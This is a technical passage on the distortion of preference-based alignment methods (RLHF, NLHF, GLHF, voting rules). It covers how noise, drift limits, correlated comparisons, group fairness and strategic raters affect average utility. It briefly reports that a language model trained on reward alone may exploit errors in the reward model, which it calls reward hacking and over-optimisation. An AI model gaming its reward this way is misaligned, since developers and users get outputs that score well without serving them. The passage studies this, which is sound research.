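With exact rankings, plurality had the better guarantee, because the distortion of Borda and Copeland had no upper limit. With noisy comparisons, Borda and Copeland have upper limits that don't depend on the number of options, m, while plurality's distortion is at least on the order of min(m, e^β).

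Noise helps Borda and Copeland because it stops a worthless option from winning. In the election with three blocs, Y beat each rival even if all voters valued only their favourite. With β at 5, voters who value neither Y nor its opponent are equally likely to choose either, and Y's share against each rival falls from 67% to 34%.

Plurality still suffers from vote splitting. Suppose 98 of 100 people value 99 similar answers at 1 and W at 0, while the other two value only W. With β at 5, the two supporters of W rank it first 60% of the time, which gives it 1.2% of all first places. The other answers split the rest, just under 1% each. W wins with an average utility of 0.02. Any other answer would have averaged 0.98, so the regret is 0.96.

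This example also depends on how utilities are scaled. If each person's utilities had to add up to 1, the 98 people would value each of their 99 answers at only about 0.01, and W would have the highest average. The limits for Borda and Copeland hold on either scale, but the lower limit for plurality applies only when someone who likes 99 answers can value all of them highly. That assumption seems reasonable for a chat assistant, because nearly all of its candidate answers may be good.

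#### What still separates Borda from maximal lotteries

Borda can do worse than maximal lotteries because it counts wins against every opponent, including irrelevant ones. Gölz and colleagues show this with three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, and comparisons that nearly always involve *b*. With β at 5, their construction can have these groups:

| Share of people | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* |
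|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 16% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 64% | 0 | 0 | Just over 0.1 |

The average utility is 0.27 for *a* and 0.08 for *c*. Against *b*, *a* wins half of the comparisons and *c* wins very slightly more than half, so *c* gets the highest reward. People would choose *a* over *c* 59% of the time, but the developer rarely shows them that pair. Showing every pair equally often would not rule out the problem, because many copies of *b* on the list would have the same effect.

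Copeland has the weakness of ignoring the size of each victory. Alipour and Goyal found that its distortion, like Borda's, can be close to β when β is large. They also proved that any rule that uses only rounded majority margins and no lottery has a distortion of at least about 0.625β for large β, compared with 0.5β for maximal lotteries.

### Instant runoff and other rules that rely on first places

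Neither Gölz and colleagues nor Alipour and Goyal analyse instant runoff. But an election that Alipour and Goyal constructed for random dictator, the rule that picks a random voter's favourite, also shows how badly instant runoff can do.

In a version with 100 options, voters form 99 equal groups. Each group values its own favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.5 and everything else at 0. With β at 10, the compromise comes first on about 0.7% of ballots and each favourite on about 1.0%. Instant runoff therefore eliminates the compromise first and elects one of the favourites. The winner's average utility is 1/99, or about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the compromise, so the ratio is 49.5 and the regret is 0.49. Plurality does equally badly, while Borda and Copeland choose the compromise, which beats each favourite head to head with about 98% of the votes.

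If the compromise is worth 0.175 instead, instant runoff also eliminates it first when β is 5, with a ratio of about 17. These examples give the lower limits for instant runoff in the table, but they don't show how much worse it can get. Instant runoff does avoid plurality's failure with the 99 similar answers. As it eliminates them, most of their votes pass to the similar answers that remain, and W loses.

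Random dictator occasionally chooses the compromise, so it does slightly better here, with a ratio of about 37. Alipour and Goyal proved that random dictator's distortion is at least of order m in the limit of large β and never exceeds m·e^β.

Plurality Veto has the best possible metric distortion of any deterministic rule. When the number of options, m, is large and β is in a suitable range, its distortion here is at least (β ln m)/6. With 400 options and β at 10, this is 9.99, about the same as Borda's upper limit of 10.0. Plurality Veto's guarantee is certain to be worse than Borda's only when there are more options than that.

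### How realistic the Bradley–Terry model is

All of these guarantees depend on β, which Gölz and colleagues set by assuming that a person comparing the worst possible option with the best picks the worst 1% of the time. This gives a β of 4.60 and a distortion of 2.34 for maximal lotteries. An error rate of 10% would lower the distortion to 1.37, and a rate of 0.1% would raise it to 3.46. If people never made errors, the distortion would have no upper limit, as in the classical setting without normalised utilities.

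A developer cannot estimate β from pooled comparisons made by different people, because disagreement between people looks the same as randomness in each person's choices. In the electorate with the special option *a*, every comparison splits 50–50 even though β is 5, so someone who saw only the totals might conclude that people were choosing at random. Asking one person the same question twice may not help either, if they remember their first answer or habitually choose one way.

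The assumption that everyone has the same β is even more important. Doubling a person's β has the same effect on their choices as doubling all their utilities, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether someone chooses carefully or cares a lot. Suppose the 51 lukewarm supporters of X are very consistent, with a β of 60, while the other 49 people have a β of 5. X then wins 51% of the comparisons, and majority rule chooses the worse option again. In effect, the model uses people's errors as the common unit of utility, which, like Ng's smallest perceptible increment of happiness, may not be worth the same to everyone.

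The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that how often people make errors depends only on the difference in utility between the two answers, but a small difference can be obvious. If two answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the one without it. Under the model, this agreement implies a large difference in utility, even though the mistake hardly matters to anyone. Near-duplicate answers are common in preference training, so this could happen often.

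Alipour and Goyal also point out a mismatch in their model, where voters respond to differences in utility but distortion measures ratios. If everyone values one option at 0.2 and another at 0.01, the first is 20 times as good, yet with β at 5 the second still gets 28% of the votes. Goyal and Sarmasarkar's metric model avoids this mismatch by letting errors depend on the ratio of two distances. But it requires voters and options to fit into one space, and Alipour and Goyal cite the political scientist Donald Stokes, who argued in 1963 that real electorates don't fit such models.

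## Average utility lost when a model is trained on comparisons, 2025 to 2026

The guarantees in the last section assume that training can make a model give any answer, however rarely it gave that answer before. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to its reference model. This limit makes RLHF's worst case far worse but leaves NLHF's guarantee unchanged.

### Why training stays near the reference model

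A reward model is only an estimate of what people prefer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* calls this reward hacking. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. RLHF then looks for the policy π that maximises

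average reward − λ · KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all answers a, is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π_ref(a)].

The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical. It grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that were rare in the reference model. The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r(a)/λ), where r(a) is its reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

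Suppose the political assistant's reference model declines 80% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 10% of the time. The last section's fitted rewards were 0.61 for Both sides, 0.20 for Take a position and 0 for Decline. With λ at 0.5, RLHF produces the second row of this table:

| Policy | Decline | Both sides | Take a position | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.488 |
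| After RLHF | 62.1% | 26.3% | 11.6% | 0.541 |
| Best policy with the same KL divergence | 63.6% | 26.8% | 9.6% | 0.542 |

Gölz and colleagues compare the trained model with the best policy within the limit, so distortion with a reference model leaves out the utility lost to the limit itself. In this example, the best policy within the limit yields 0.542. Always answering with Both sides would yield 0.775, but no policy this close to the reference model can do that. RLHF therefore loses less than 0.001 by this measure, although average utility is 0.23 lower than it would be without the limit.

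The analysis limits the KL divergence with a fixed maximum instead of a penalty. The two versions are equivalent, since any policy that is best under a penalty is also best within some maximum. But the maximum has to be set in advance. If the benchmark depended on how far training had moved the model, a method that always returned the reference model unchanged would score a perfect 1, because it would be compared only with itself.

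### How RLHF can misorder the answers that remain

Gölz and colleagues proved that with a limit on drift, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. Their construction has three options. People nearly always compare the other two with *c*, but the reference model almost never produces *c*. Here is a version with β at 5:

| Share of people | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
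| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Both *a* and *b* usually lose to *c*, but *b* wins slightly more often, in 3.6% of comparisons versus 3.2% for *a*. The small group nearly always picks *b* over *c* but has no preference between *a* and *c*. The large group rarely picks either over *c*, and picks *a* only slightly more often than *b* (1.8% versus 0.7%).

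In a direct comparison, people choose *a* over *b* 71% of the time. The developer's data rarely include this comparison if *c* appears 150 times as often as *a* or *b*, or has 150 near-copies. The reward model then fits the common comparisons at the expense of the rare one. It assigns rewards of 0 to *a*, 0.03 to *b* and 3.35 to *c*, which imply that people would choose *b* over *a* slightly more than half the time.

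Without a limit on drift, this mistake would do no harm, because *c* has the highest reward and is also the best option. But suppose the reference model gives *a* and *b* almost half the probability each and *c* practically none, and the maximum divergence is 1. Moving all the probability to *a* or to *b* produces a divergence of only 0.69, while raising *c*'s probability noticeably would produce far more. RLHF therefore moves the probability to *b*, for an average utility of 0.03, while the best policy within the limit puts it on *a*, for an average utility of 0.194, or 6.5 times as much.

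As β grows, an ever smaller group is enough to put *b* ahead. In the general proof, the small group makes up 10/(10 + e^β) of the population and the large group values *a* at 1/β. The ratio between the averages of *a* and *b* is then

e^β / (10β),

or about 220 when β is 10 and 22,000 when it is 15. The regret falls at the same time, from 0.10 to 0.07, because *a* itself is worth only about 1/β.

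The construction also works only if *c* is extremely rare in the reference model. If its probability were one in a million, RLHF could raise it to about 9.5% under the same limit. In the example with β at 5, the best policy's average utility would then be 0.23, only 1.2 times the trained model's 0.19.

### Why NLHF keeps its guarantee

NLHF looks for a policy that no other policy within the limit beats in more than half of comparisons, and it has no reward model that could misorder *a* and *b*. In the example above, the choice is almost entirely between *a* and *b*, and *a* wins their direct comparisons, so NLHF chooses *a* and loses no utility.

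Gölz and colleagues use a short argument from game theory to show that NLHF's guarantee holds in general:

1. Imagine a game between two players. Each chooses a policy within the limit, and people compare an answer drawn from one policy with an answer drawn from the other. A player's score is their share of wins minus their share of losses.
2. The game treats both players alike, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Each can therefore choose a policy that at least breaks even against every policy the other could choose. NLHF finds such a policy.
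3. The policy with the highest average utility is one of those the opponent could choose, so NLHF's policy wins at least half of its comparisons with it.
4. By the straight-line bounds from the last section, the best policy's average utility is then at most D times that of NLHF's policy. When β is 5, D is 2.53.

The same argument works for other limits on drift, provided that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. It also works when some pairs of answers appear in the data more often than others, as long as every pair appears often enough to estimate which answer would win. Meeting this second condition can take a lot of data. In the three-option example, a developer who draws answers independently would compare *a* with *b* only about once in every 11,600 draws, so seeing that pair 100 times would take more than a million draws.

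A ratio of 2.53 would still be a large loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, proved a tighter limit for people who mostly agree. Applied to NLHF and a whole population, it is

regret ≤ (D − 1) × (average utility if everyone got their own favourite − average utility of the best policy).

If everyone shares a favourite answer and the limit on drift allows the model to always give it, the difference in brackets is 0, so NLHF loses no utility. In the political assistant example, without a limit on drift, each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and Both sides averages 0.775. With β at 5, NLHF's regret is at most 1.53 × 0.225, or about 0.35, whereas the general guarantee gives a bound of 0.47. Its actual regret is 0, because Both sides still wins both of its head-to-head comparisons.

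### When the comparison data match the reference model

The exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, and *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) takes up this question. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

Oko and colleagues study RLHF with clipped rewards, in which the developer limits how extreme a reward can be. They measure the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model by B, an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in the two. B is 6.9 if no answer is more than 1,000 times as common in one as in the other, and 13.8 if the limit is a million times.

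They analysed several ranges of strength for the penalty on drift. In a representative one, the distortion is of order

β × B,

apart from logarithmic factors. They proved this as both an upper and a lower limit, so some elections do produce a loss of this size. The distortion can therefore grow exponentially in β only if B does too. In the three-option construction it can, because the reference probability of *c* can be as close to zero as the proof requires.

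If the comparison data and the reference model match exactly, RLHF's distortion is of order β. When β is large and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee better than about β/2, so RLHF is then optimal up to a constant factor. However, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for the Borda count also applies in the matching case, so RLHF's guarantee can be nearly twice as bad as NLHF's.

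#### How large the mismatch could be

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its lay summary that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Whether it is extreme depends on where the compared answers come from. A developer can avoid a mismatch by having the reference model write the answers. Reusing comparisons of another model's answers may create one, even if the two models are similar.

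A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences accumulate. If one model gives every token in a 200-token answer 1.1 times the probability that the other does, it is about 190 million times as likely to write the full answer, and B is at least 19. This may not harm anyone, since the other model may write an equivalent answer in different words, but a small difference in style could still produce a large B and a weak guarantee.

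The prompts can differ too, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats this mismatch separately from a mismatch in policies. Gölz and colleagues study one prompt at a time. They assume that training can find the best policy for each prompt, and leave out the errors a reward model makes in generalising from one prompt to another. They also let the reward model assign any reward to any answer, so their results don't cover the linear reward models that can overrule a unanimous preference.

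Both papers assume the Bradley–Terry model. The last section gave reasons why people's errors may not show how much they care. If they don't, neither guarantee is reliable, even if the data match the reference model.

### Experiments

One way to correct a mismatch is to weight some comparisons more than others. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* does this for methods such as DPO. It weights the training objective by a ratio that accounts for the reference model's probabilities, and caps the ratio so that a few examples cannot dominate. In experiments, this reduced over-optimisation, in which training exploits errors in the learned reward. This is evidence that correcting for the reference model can help in practice, but less over-optimisation may not mean higher average utility among people who disagree.

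Brodkey and colleagues measured utility more directly, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per respondent from the ratings, trained on those comparisons alone, and used held-out ratings to calculate how satisfied people would be with the result. They compared NLHF's choice with the best fixed mixture of coffees for each of several groups of respondents. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28.

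Part of that loss comes from serving everybody the same mixture, since the best mixture for one group may not suit another. But 1.28 is still much lower than the 2.53 that NLHF guarantees when β is 5. The experiment doesn't test the harder part of preference training, because people can easily compare all four coffees, whereas a language model can give a vast number of answers and has to generalise from the few that people saw. In a second, exploratory study, Brodkey and colleagues used six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings.

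### Correlated comparisons and public leaderboards

Oko and colleagues' measure of mismatch concerns how often each answer appears, but RLHF can also go wrong because of which answers are paired. Gölz and colleagues proved that if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any β, even when drift is unrestricted.

Their proof uses a chain of options and three equal groups of people. At each step, the group that values the current option most gets nothing from the next one, while the other two groups each gain a little less than half of what the first group loses. With β at 5, the chain begins like this:

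| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Wins against the previous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Each option beats the one before it because two of the three groups prefer it, but average utility falls at each step. If the developer almost always compares neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise from each option to the next and RLHF chooses the last one. People would choose option 1 over option 4 in 56% of direct comparisons, but the developer hardly ever shows them that pair.

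As the chain gets longer, the last option's average utility approaches zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. But the regret cannot exceed 1/3, and the ratio grows slowly. With β at 5, the ratio reaches 10 only when there are more than 200 options.

All the options appear about equally often in these comparisons, except the two at the ends, which appear half as often. The reference model in the proof gives every option the same probability, so there is almost no mismatch of the kind B measures. This shows that a small B does not protect ordinary RLHF without clipped rewards when comparisons are correlated. NLHF keeps its guarantee because it uses the result for each pair separately.

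The same problem could affect public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits its rewards the same way RLHF does. The leaderboard only ranks existing models, so no limit on drift applies. Gölz and colleagues define a model's usability as its average utility for a random user with a random prompt. When β is large, another model's usability can be nearly β times that of the top-ranked model, even if the site draws the models independently.

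Chatbot Arena doesn't show all models equally often, so a chain could form if each new model was mostly compared with its immediate predecessor and was better for two thirds of users but worse for the rest. This is only a possibility, because nobody can calculate usability from the votes alone. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the Copeland rule or maximal lotteries would rank models more reliably.

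Low average utility also matters less on a leaderboard than in a model that everyone has to share, because leaderboard users can pick a lower-ranked model that suits them better if they have a way to find it.

### Options described by their features

A chatbot has too many possible answers to list, so a guarantee that weakens with every added option is of little use. The guarantees for Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries avoid this problem by assuming that people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026; first released in 2025) avoids it for exact rankings by assuming that utilities depend on a limited number of features.

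In this model, each option is a list of d numbers measuring how much it has of each feature, and each voter is a list of d weights on those features. All the numbers are zero or more, and each list adds up to 1. A voter's utility for an option is the sum of the option's features weighted by the voter's weights, like the scores of the last section's linear reward models. If the features are detail and brevity, for example, a voter with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 values an answer with features of 0.7 and 0.3 at 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

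The linear model makes distortion less sensitive to near-duplicates because an option's utility depends only on its own features and the voter's weights. When each voter's utilities must instead add up to 1, adding a copy of an option changes the utilities the other options can have.

Plurality's distortion still grows in proportion to m × d when there are at least as many voters as options. Suppose there are five features and 100 voters. Forty-nine identical answers have only the first feature, and four other answers each have only one of the remaining features. Ninety-seven voters care only about the first feature, and they split their votes so that none of the identical answers gets more than two. The last three voters care equally about the other four features, and all vote for the same answer, W. Plurality elects W, whose average utility is 0.0075, compared with 0.97 for any of the 49.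 Instant runoff avoids this loss, as it did in the earlier examples of vote splitting.

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik propose a simple change to plurality, which they call maximum coordinate plurality. For each feature, this rule keeps one option that has the most of that feature, then holds a plurality vote among the options kept. In the example, that leaves one of the 49 copies and the four other answers, and the copy wins with 97 votes.

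The distortion of this rule is at most d³, however many options there are. The proof requires every voter's list of weights to be a mixture of the options' lists:

1. Each voter gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d.
2. Since the voter's weights are a mixture of the options' features, at least one option has that much of the feature. The rule keeps an option with as much or more, so the voter values it at 1/d² or more.
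3. At most d options remain, so the winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the voters. Its average utility is at least 1/d³, and no option's average can exceed 1.

Choosing by lottery gives a much better guarantee, as it did for utilities that add up to 1:

| Rule | Distortion with d features and m options |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Order of m × d, with at least m voters |
| Maximum coordinate plurality | At most d³ |
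| Any deterministic rule | At least the order of d² |
| Linear stable lottery | Order of √d |
| Any randomised rule | At least the order of √d |

The linear stable lottery picks one of two methods with equal probability. The first draws a committee of √d options so that, on average, at most 1/√d of the voters prefer any given option to the whole committee. It then picks one member at random. The second method ignores the ballots and mixes options so that their average features are as even as possible. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik proved that the lottery has an average utility of at least 1/d.

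Let U be the best option's average utility. Voters who prefer it to the whole committee contribute at most 1/√d to U, and everyone else values some committee member at least as much. The average utilities of the committee's members therefore add up to at least U − 1/√d. Adding half of each method's result gives

(U − 1/√d) / (2√d) + 1/(2d) = U / (2√d),

so the distortion is at most 2√d. With 100 features the limit is 20, whether there are a hundred options or a billion.

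Boutilier and colleagues' harmonic rule loses its good guarantee in this model. Its distortion has no limit that depends only on d, because duplicate options still collect points but no longer restrict what the other options can be worth. For rules that use only the rankings and not the options' features, the best guarantee Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik found is of order d.

These results could apply to preference training, since *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is a case of linear social choice whenever utilities are linear. But a language model may represent an answer with thousands of features. With 4,000 features, the limit of 2√d is about 126, far above the 2.53 that NLHF guarantees for noisy comparisons with β at 5. The linear guarantee needs no assumption about how people make errors, but it requires their full, exact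 rankings. It also places no limit on how far the chosen policy may be from a reference model.

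## Who bears the loss, and whether raters answer truthfully, 2025 to 2026

A model can have a high average utility and still serve some people badly. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant for help with their tax forms, and it can give either technical or plain explanations:

| | Technical | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 10 people | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Average utility | 0.82 | 0.85 |

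With β at 5, people pick Technical in 50.8% of comparisons, so without a limit on drift both RLHF and NLHF choose it. The regret is only 0.03, but the ten people lose 0.75 each, while the other ninety are slightly better off than they would be with Plain.

### Groupwise distortion

Brodkey and colleagues measure this kind of loss with groupwise distortion. For each group, they divide the highest average utility that any one mixture of answers could give its members by the average utility the model gives them. In the tax example, the distortion is 1.04 for the whole population and 8.5 for the ten people. NLHF's guarantee of 2.53 applies only to the population as a whole.

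A chat assistant often knows something about its users from their settings and past conversations. If it gave the ninety users technical explanations and the other ten plain ones, average utility would be 0.895, more than any single answer can achieve. The population's distortion would then be 0.95, which is below 1 because the benchmark is still one mixture for everybody.

When groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately for each. But one user may be under 30, a parent and a coffee expert, and 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues designed groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) for this case:

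1. GLHF keeps a mixture of answers for each group, starting from the reference model.
2. It serves each user a weighted average of the mixtures for all the groups they belong to.
3. When the user compares two answers, GLHF moves those groups' mixtures towards the winner, within the limit on drift. It also gives more weight to mixtures that seem better than the one it served.
4. The finished policy is the average of the policies from every round.

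With enough comparisons, every group's distortion is at most D, the limit that NLHF achieves for the population. If one of the two compared answers always comes from the current policy, the main part of the error is of order

√[(m − 1) · log K / (T · p)],

where m is the number of answers, K the number of groups, T the number of comparisons and p the group's share of the population. A group with 1% of the users therefore needs ten times as many comparisons as a group with 10%. Going from ten groups to a thousand only triples the number needed. No method can guarantee less than D if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, but the tighter limit for people who mostly agree applies to each group separately.

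The coffee experiment from the last section tested this with 3,369 respondents and six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and having children. In their second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-off group:

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
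|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained equal mixture | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, both methods that ignored groups raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. Under both methods, the worst-off group did worse than it would have with no training. The equal mixture did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

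These comparisons contained no errors, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. With β at 4, the coffee figures were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, so the benefit may be smaller for groups that a developer picks without seeing any data first. GLHF also protects only the groups that the developer names in advance.

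### Goals other than the average

If the ninety people valued Plain at 0.8 instead of 0.85, Technical would have the higher average, 0.82 to 0.805. Choosing it would then have no regret, although the ten people would be as badly off as before. Anyone who still objected to Technical would have to appeal to a goal other than maximizing the average.

Armstrong and Mattei study a family of goals called power means:

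Mₚ(x) = [(u₁(x)ᵖ + … + uₙ(x)ᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

The formula gives the average when p is 1 and the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, when p is 0. Lower values of p give more weight to people with low utility, and higher values to people with high utility. At the extremes, only the worst-off or the best-off person counts.

Armstrong and Mattei extended the earlier result on the best points for each rank. In large electorates, the best points for rank k are the expected value of (Uᵖ − 1)/p, or of log U when p is 0, where U is the utility of a voter's k-th choice. The table applies the goals to the revised tax example and gives the best points for five options, rescaled to run from 1 to 0. The middle three rows assume utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

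| Goal | Technical | Plain | Points for first to fifth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worst-off | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Geometric mean, p = 0 | 0.722 | 0.805 | 1, 0.88, 0.72, 0.48, 0 |
| Average, p = 1 | 0.82 | 0.805 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| p = 10 | 0.891 | 0.806 | 1, 0.285, 0.065, 0.01, 0 |
| Only the happiest | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Plurality, in the last row, is the best positional rule in large electorates when the goal is to maximize the happiest voter's utility, because the highest utility in the electorate almost always comes from a voter getting their first choice. Armstrong and Mattei include this goal mainly to complete the family, and say it largely represents unfairness.

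As the worst-off count for more, the best rule has smaller point gaps between the top ranks and a larger penalty for a last place. In the limit, the best rule is veto, which elects the option with the fewest last places. The points approach veto's only if utilities stay above some positive minimum, so they don't do so for the uniform draws in the middle rows.

These results assume that voters' tastes are independent. When Armstrong and Mattei instead placed 100 voters and 20 options at random in a cube, the Borda count did almost as well as the best point system they could find, whichever goal they used. So the best voting rule may depend less on the goal when voters' preferences follow positions in a space.

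#### Setting a minimum for everyone

A developer can also maximize average utility while setting a minimum for each person. In the revised tax example, a minimum of 0.5 means the assistant can give technical explanations at most 47% of the time. Average utility falls only from 0.82 to 0.812, while the utility of the ten people rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that, with linear utilities, a floor on utility has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The paper tests this on the preferences of 2,387 people who compared language-model answers. Maximising average utility and RLHF both left some of them worse off than choosing between answers at random would have. Floors prevented this, but higher floors lowered average utility. Most of that drop was due to a few people whose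 preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

### Why the average needs to know who answered

Floors and power means require a common zero for people's utilities, which comparisons don't provide. For this reason, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single policy should maximise the average reward across types of user, where people of the same type have similar preferences.

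Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, so the data fit the old and new rewards equally well. In the revised tax example, the worst-off goal favours Plain. If we add 1 to the ten people's utilities, those become 1.1 for Technical and 1.85 for Plain, and the lowest utility anyone has is 0.9 under Technical and 0.8 under Plain. The goal now favours Technical, although nobody would answer any comparison differently.

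Shirali and colleagues proved that only a weighted sum always keeps the same order under such changes. This rules out Nash welfare and maximising the lowest reward. Weights that differ between people would also preserve the order, but the researchers say these need a strong justification. The result concerns what comparisons can support, so it doesn't show that favouring the worst-off is morally wrong. Ratings on a fixed scale would supply the zero point that comparisons lack.

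A developer also cannot learn the average from anonymous comparisons. In the electorate with the special option *a*, for example, every comparison split 50–50. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that this problem arises for any continuous model of choice if there are at least two types of user.

#### Two answers from each person

Linking two answers from the same person helps show how much people differ from each other. If everyone were indifferent between *a* and another option, two independent answers from one person would agree half the time. In the electorate with the special option, the two answers would agree about 62% of the time, because a fifth of the people nearly always pick *a*. The higher rate indicates more disagreement between people.

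Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. DPO treats the share of people who pick one answer as σ(d), where d is the average difference in reward. A closer approximation is

share ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where V is the variance of the difference between people and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In this electorate d is 0.59 and V is 4.8. Without the correction, the formula predicts that 64% of choices go to *a*. With it, the prediction is 48%, close to the true 50%. To estimate V, the developer trains a model on pairs of answers from the same person, which may concern different prompts.

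*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which a developer can learn the full distribution of preferences from two comparisons per person, and so could also pursue egalitarian goals. These studies assume linear utilities and other structure. Linearity can fix the zero point of the utility scale, which ordinary comparisons leave undetermined, and this may explain why the studies reach a more optimistic conclusion. Asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to choose, could also reveal more than a single comparison does.

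#### An answer from every type

With one answer from each type of user for every comparison, a developer can learn the policy that maximises the average reward, less the usual penalty for drift. If dᵤ is the difference in reward for type u, then under the Bradley–Terry model

P(all types pick x) / P(all types pick y) = e^(d₁ + d₂ + …).

Unanimous answers therefore reveal the sum of the differences, and the developer can train on them with an adjusted version of DPO. But this wastes a lot of data. With ten types who are all close to indifferent, only about one comparison in 512 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any direct training method of this kind must ignore every comparison that isn't unanimous to find the right policy.

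As an alternative, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the result to relabel the training data. This uses all the comparisons, but it requires training and storing several models. It also depends on sorting people into types correctly.

Survey data suggest that the difference between the Borda count and the average matters in practice. Shirali and colleagues used 5,101 Americans' answers to a question about buying an electric car to estimate rewards for three political groups. Borda's top option was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average favoured "not at all likely". Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of 1,519 survey questions.

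### One model or several

If a developer already has a reward model for each type, it could give each type its own behaviour. In the political assistant example, this would raise average utility from 0.775 to 1, because everyone would get their favourite behaviour.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A developer can cluster raters and fit a reward model to each cluster, or fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. The assistant could then show several answers, use the model that best suits the user, or pick a model at random. A developer can personalise more finely by placing each user in a shared space of preferences, which requires only a few answers from each person.

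The figure of 1 measures only how much people like the answers they receive. People may also care what the assistant tells others. If everybody hears only the political answers they prefer, the resulting changes in public debate affect everyone. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, which has led to calls for limits on it. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

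Some decisions cannot be personalised. If two patients want the same kidney, only one can receive it. But personalising the style of tax explanations while keeping the facts the same would give the ten people nearly everything they want, with little loss to anybody else.

### Raters who answer strategically

Everything above assumes that people answer honestly, but raters who know that their answers will shape a model may try to steer it. This is especially easy when training relies on people's errors to measure how much they care. In the 51-to-49 vote between X and Y, Y won with β at 5 only because the 51 lukewarm supporters of X often picked Y. If they always picked X, X would win with 51.3% and the regret would return to 0.439. They would only have to answer more consistently than they naturally would, without claiming a false preference.

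In a model with several features, one untruthful rater may be enough to distort the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that estimates each rater's preferences and maximises the average. A rater who disagrees with everyone else can pretend to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and so pull the model towards the answers they want. In the worst case, the resulting policy is worth almost nothing on average, even though a nearly ideal policy exists.

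A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method obtains at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, or 1% with 100 raters. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which restricts such methods to following one fixed person or choosing between two fixed options. Everyone else may hate that person's choice, and both fixed options may be nearly worthless.

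#### Random dictatorship and votes on separate questions

The best-known truthful rule that uses chance is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and picks that voter's favourite. A voter cannot gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the option ranked first on it wins. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if voters can have any preferences, random dictatorships are the only truthful rules that also respect unanimous choices.

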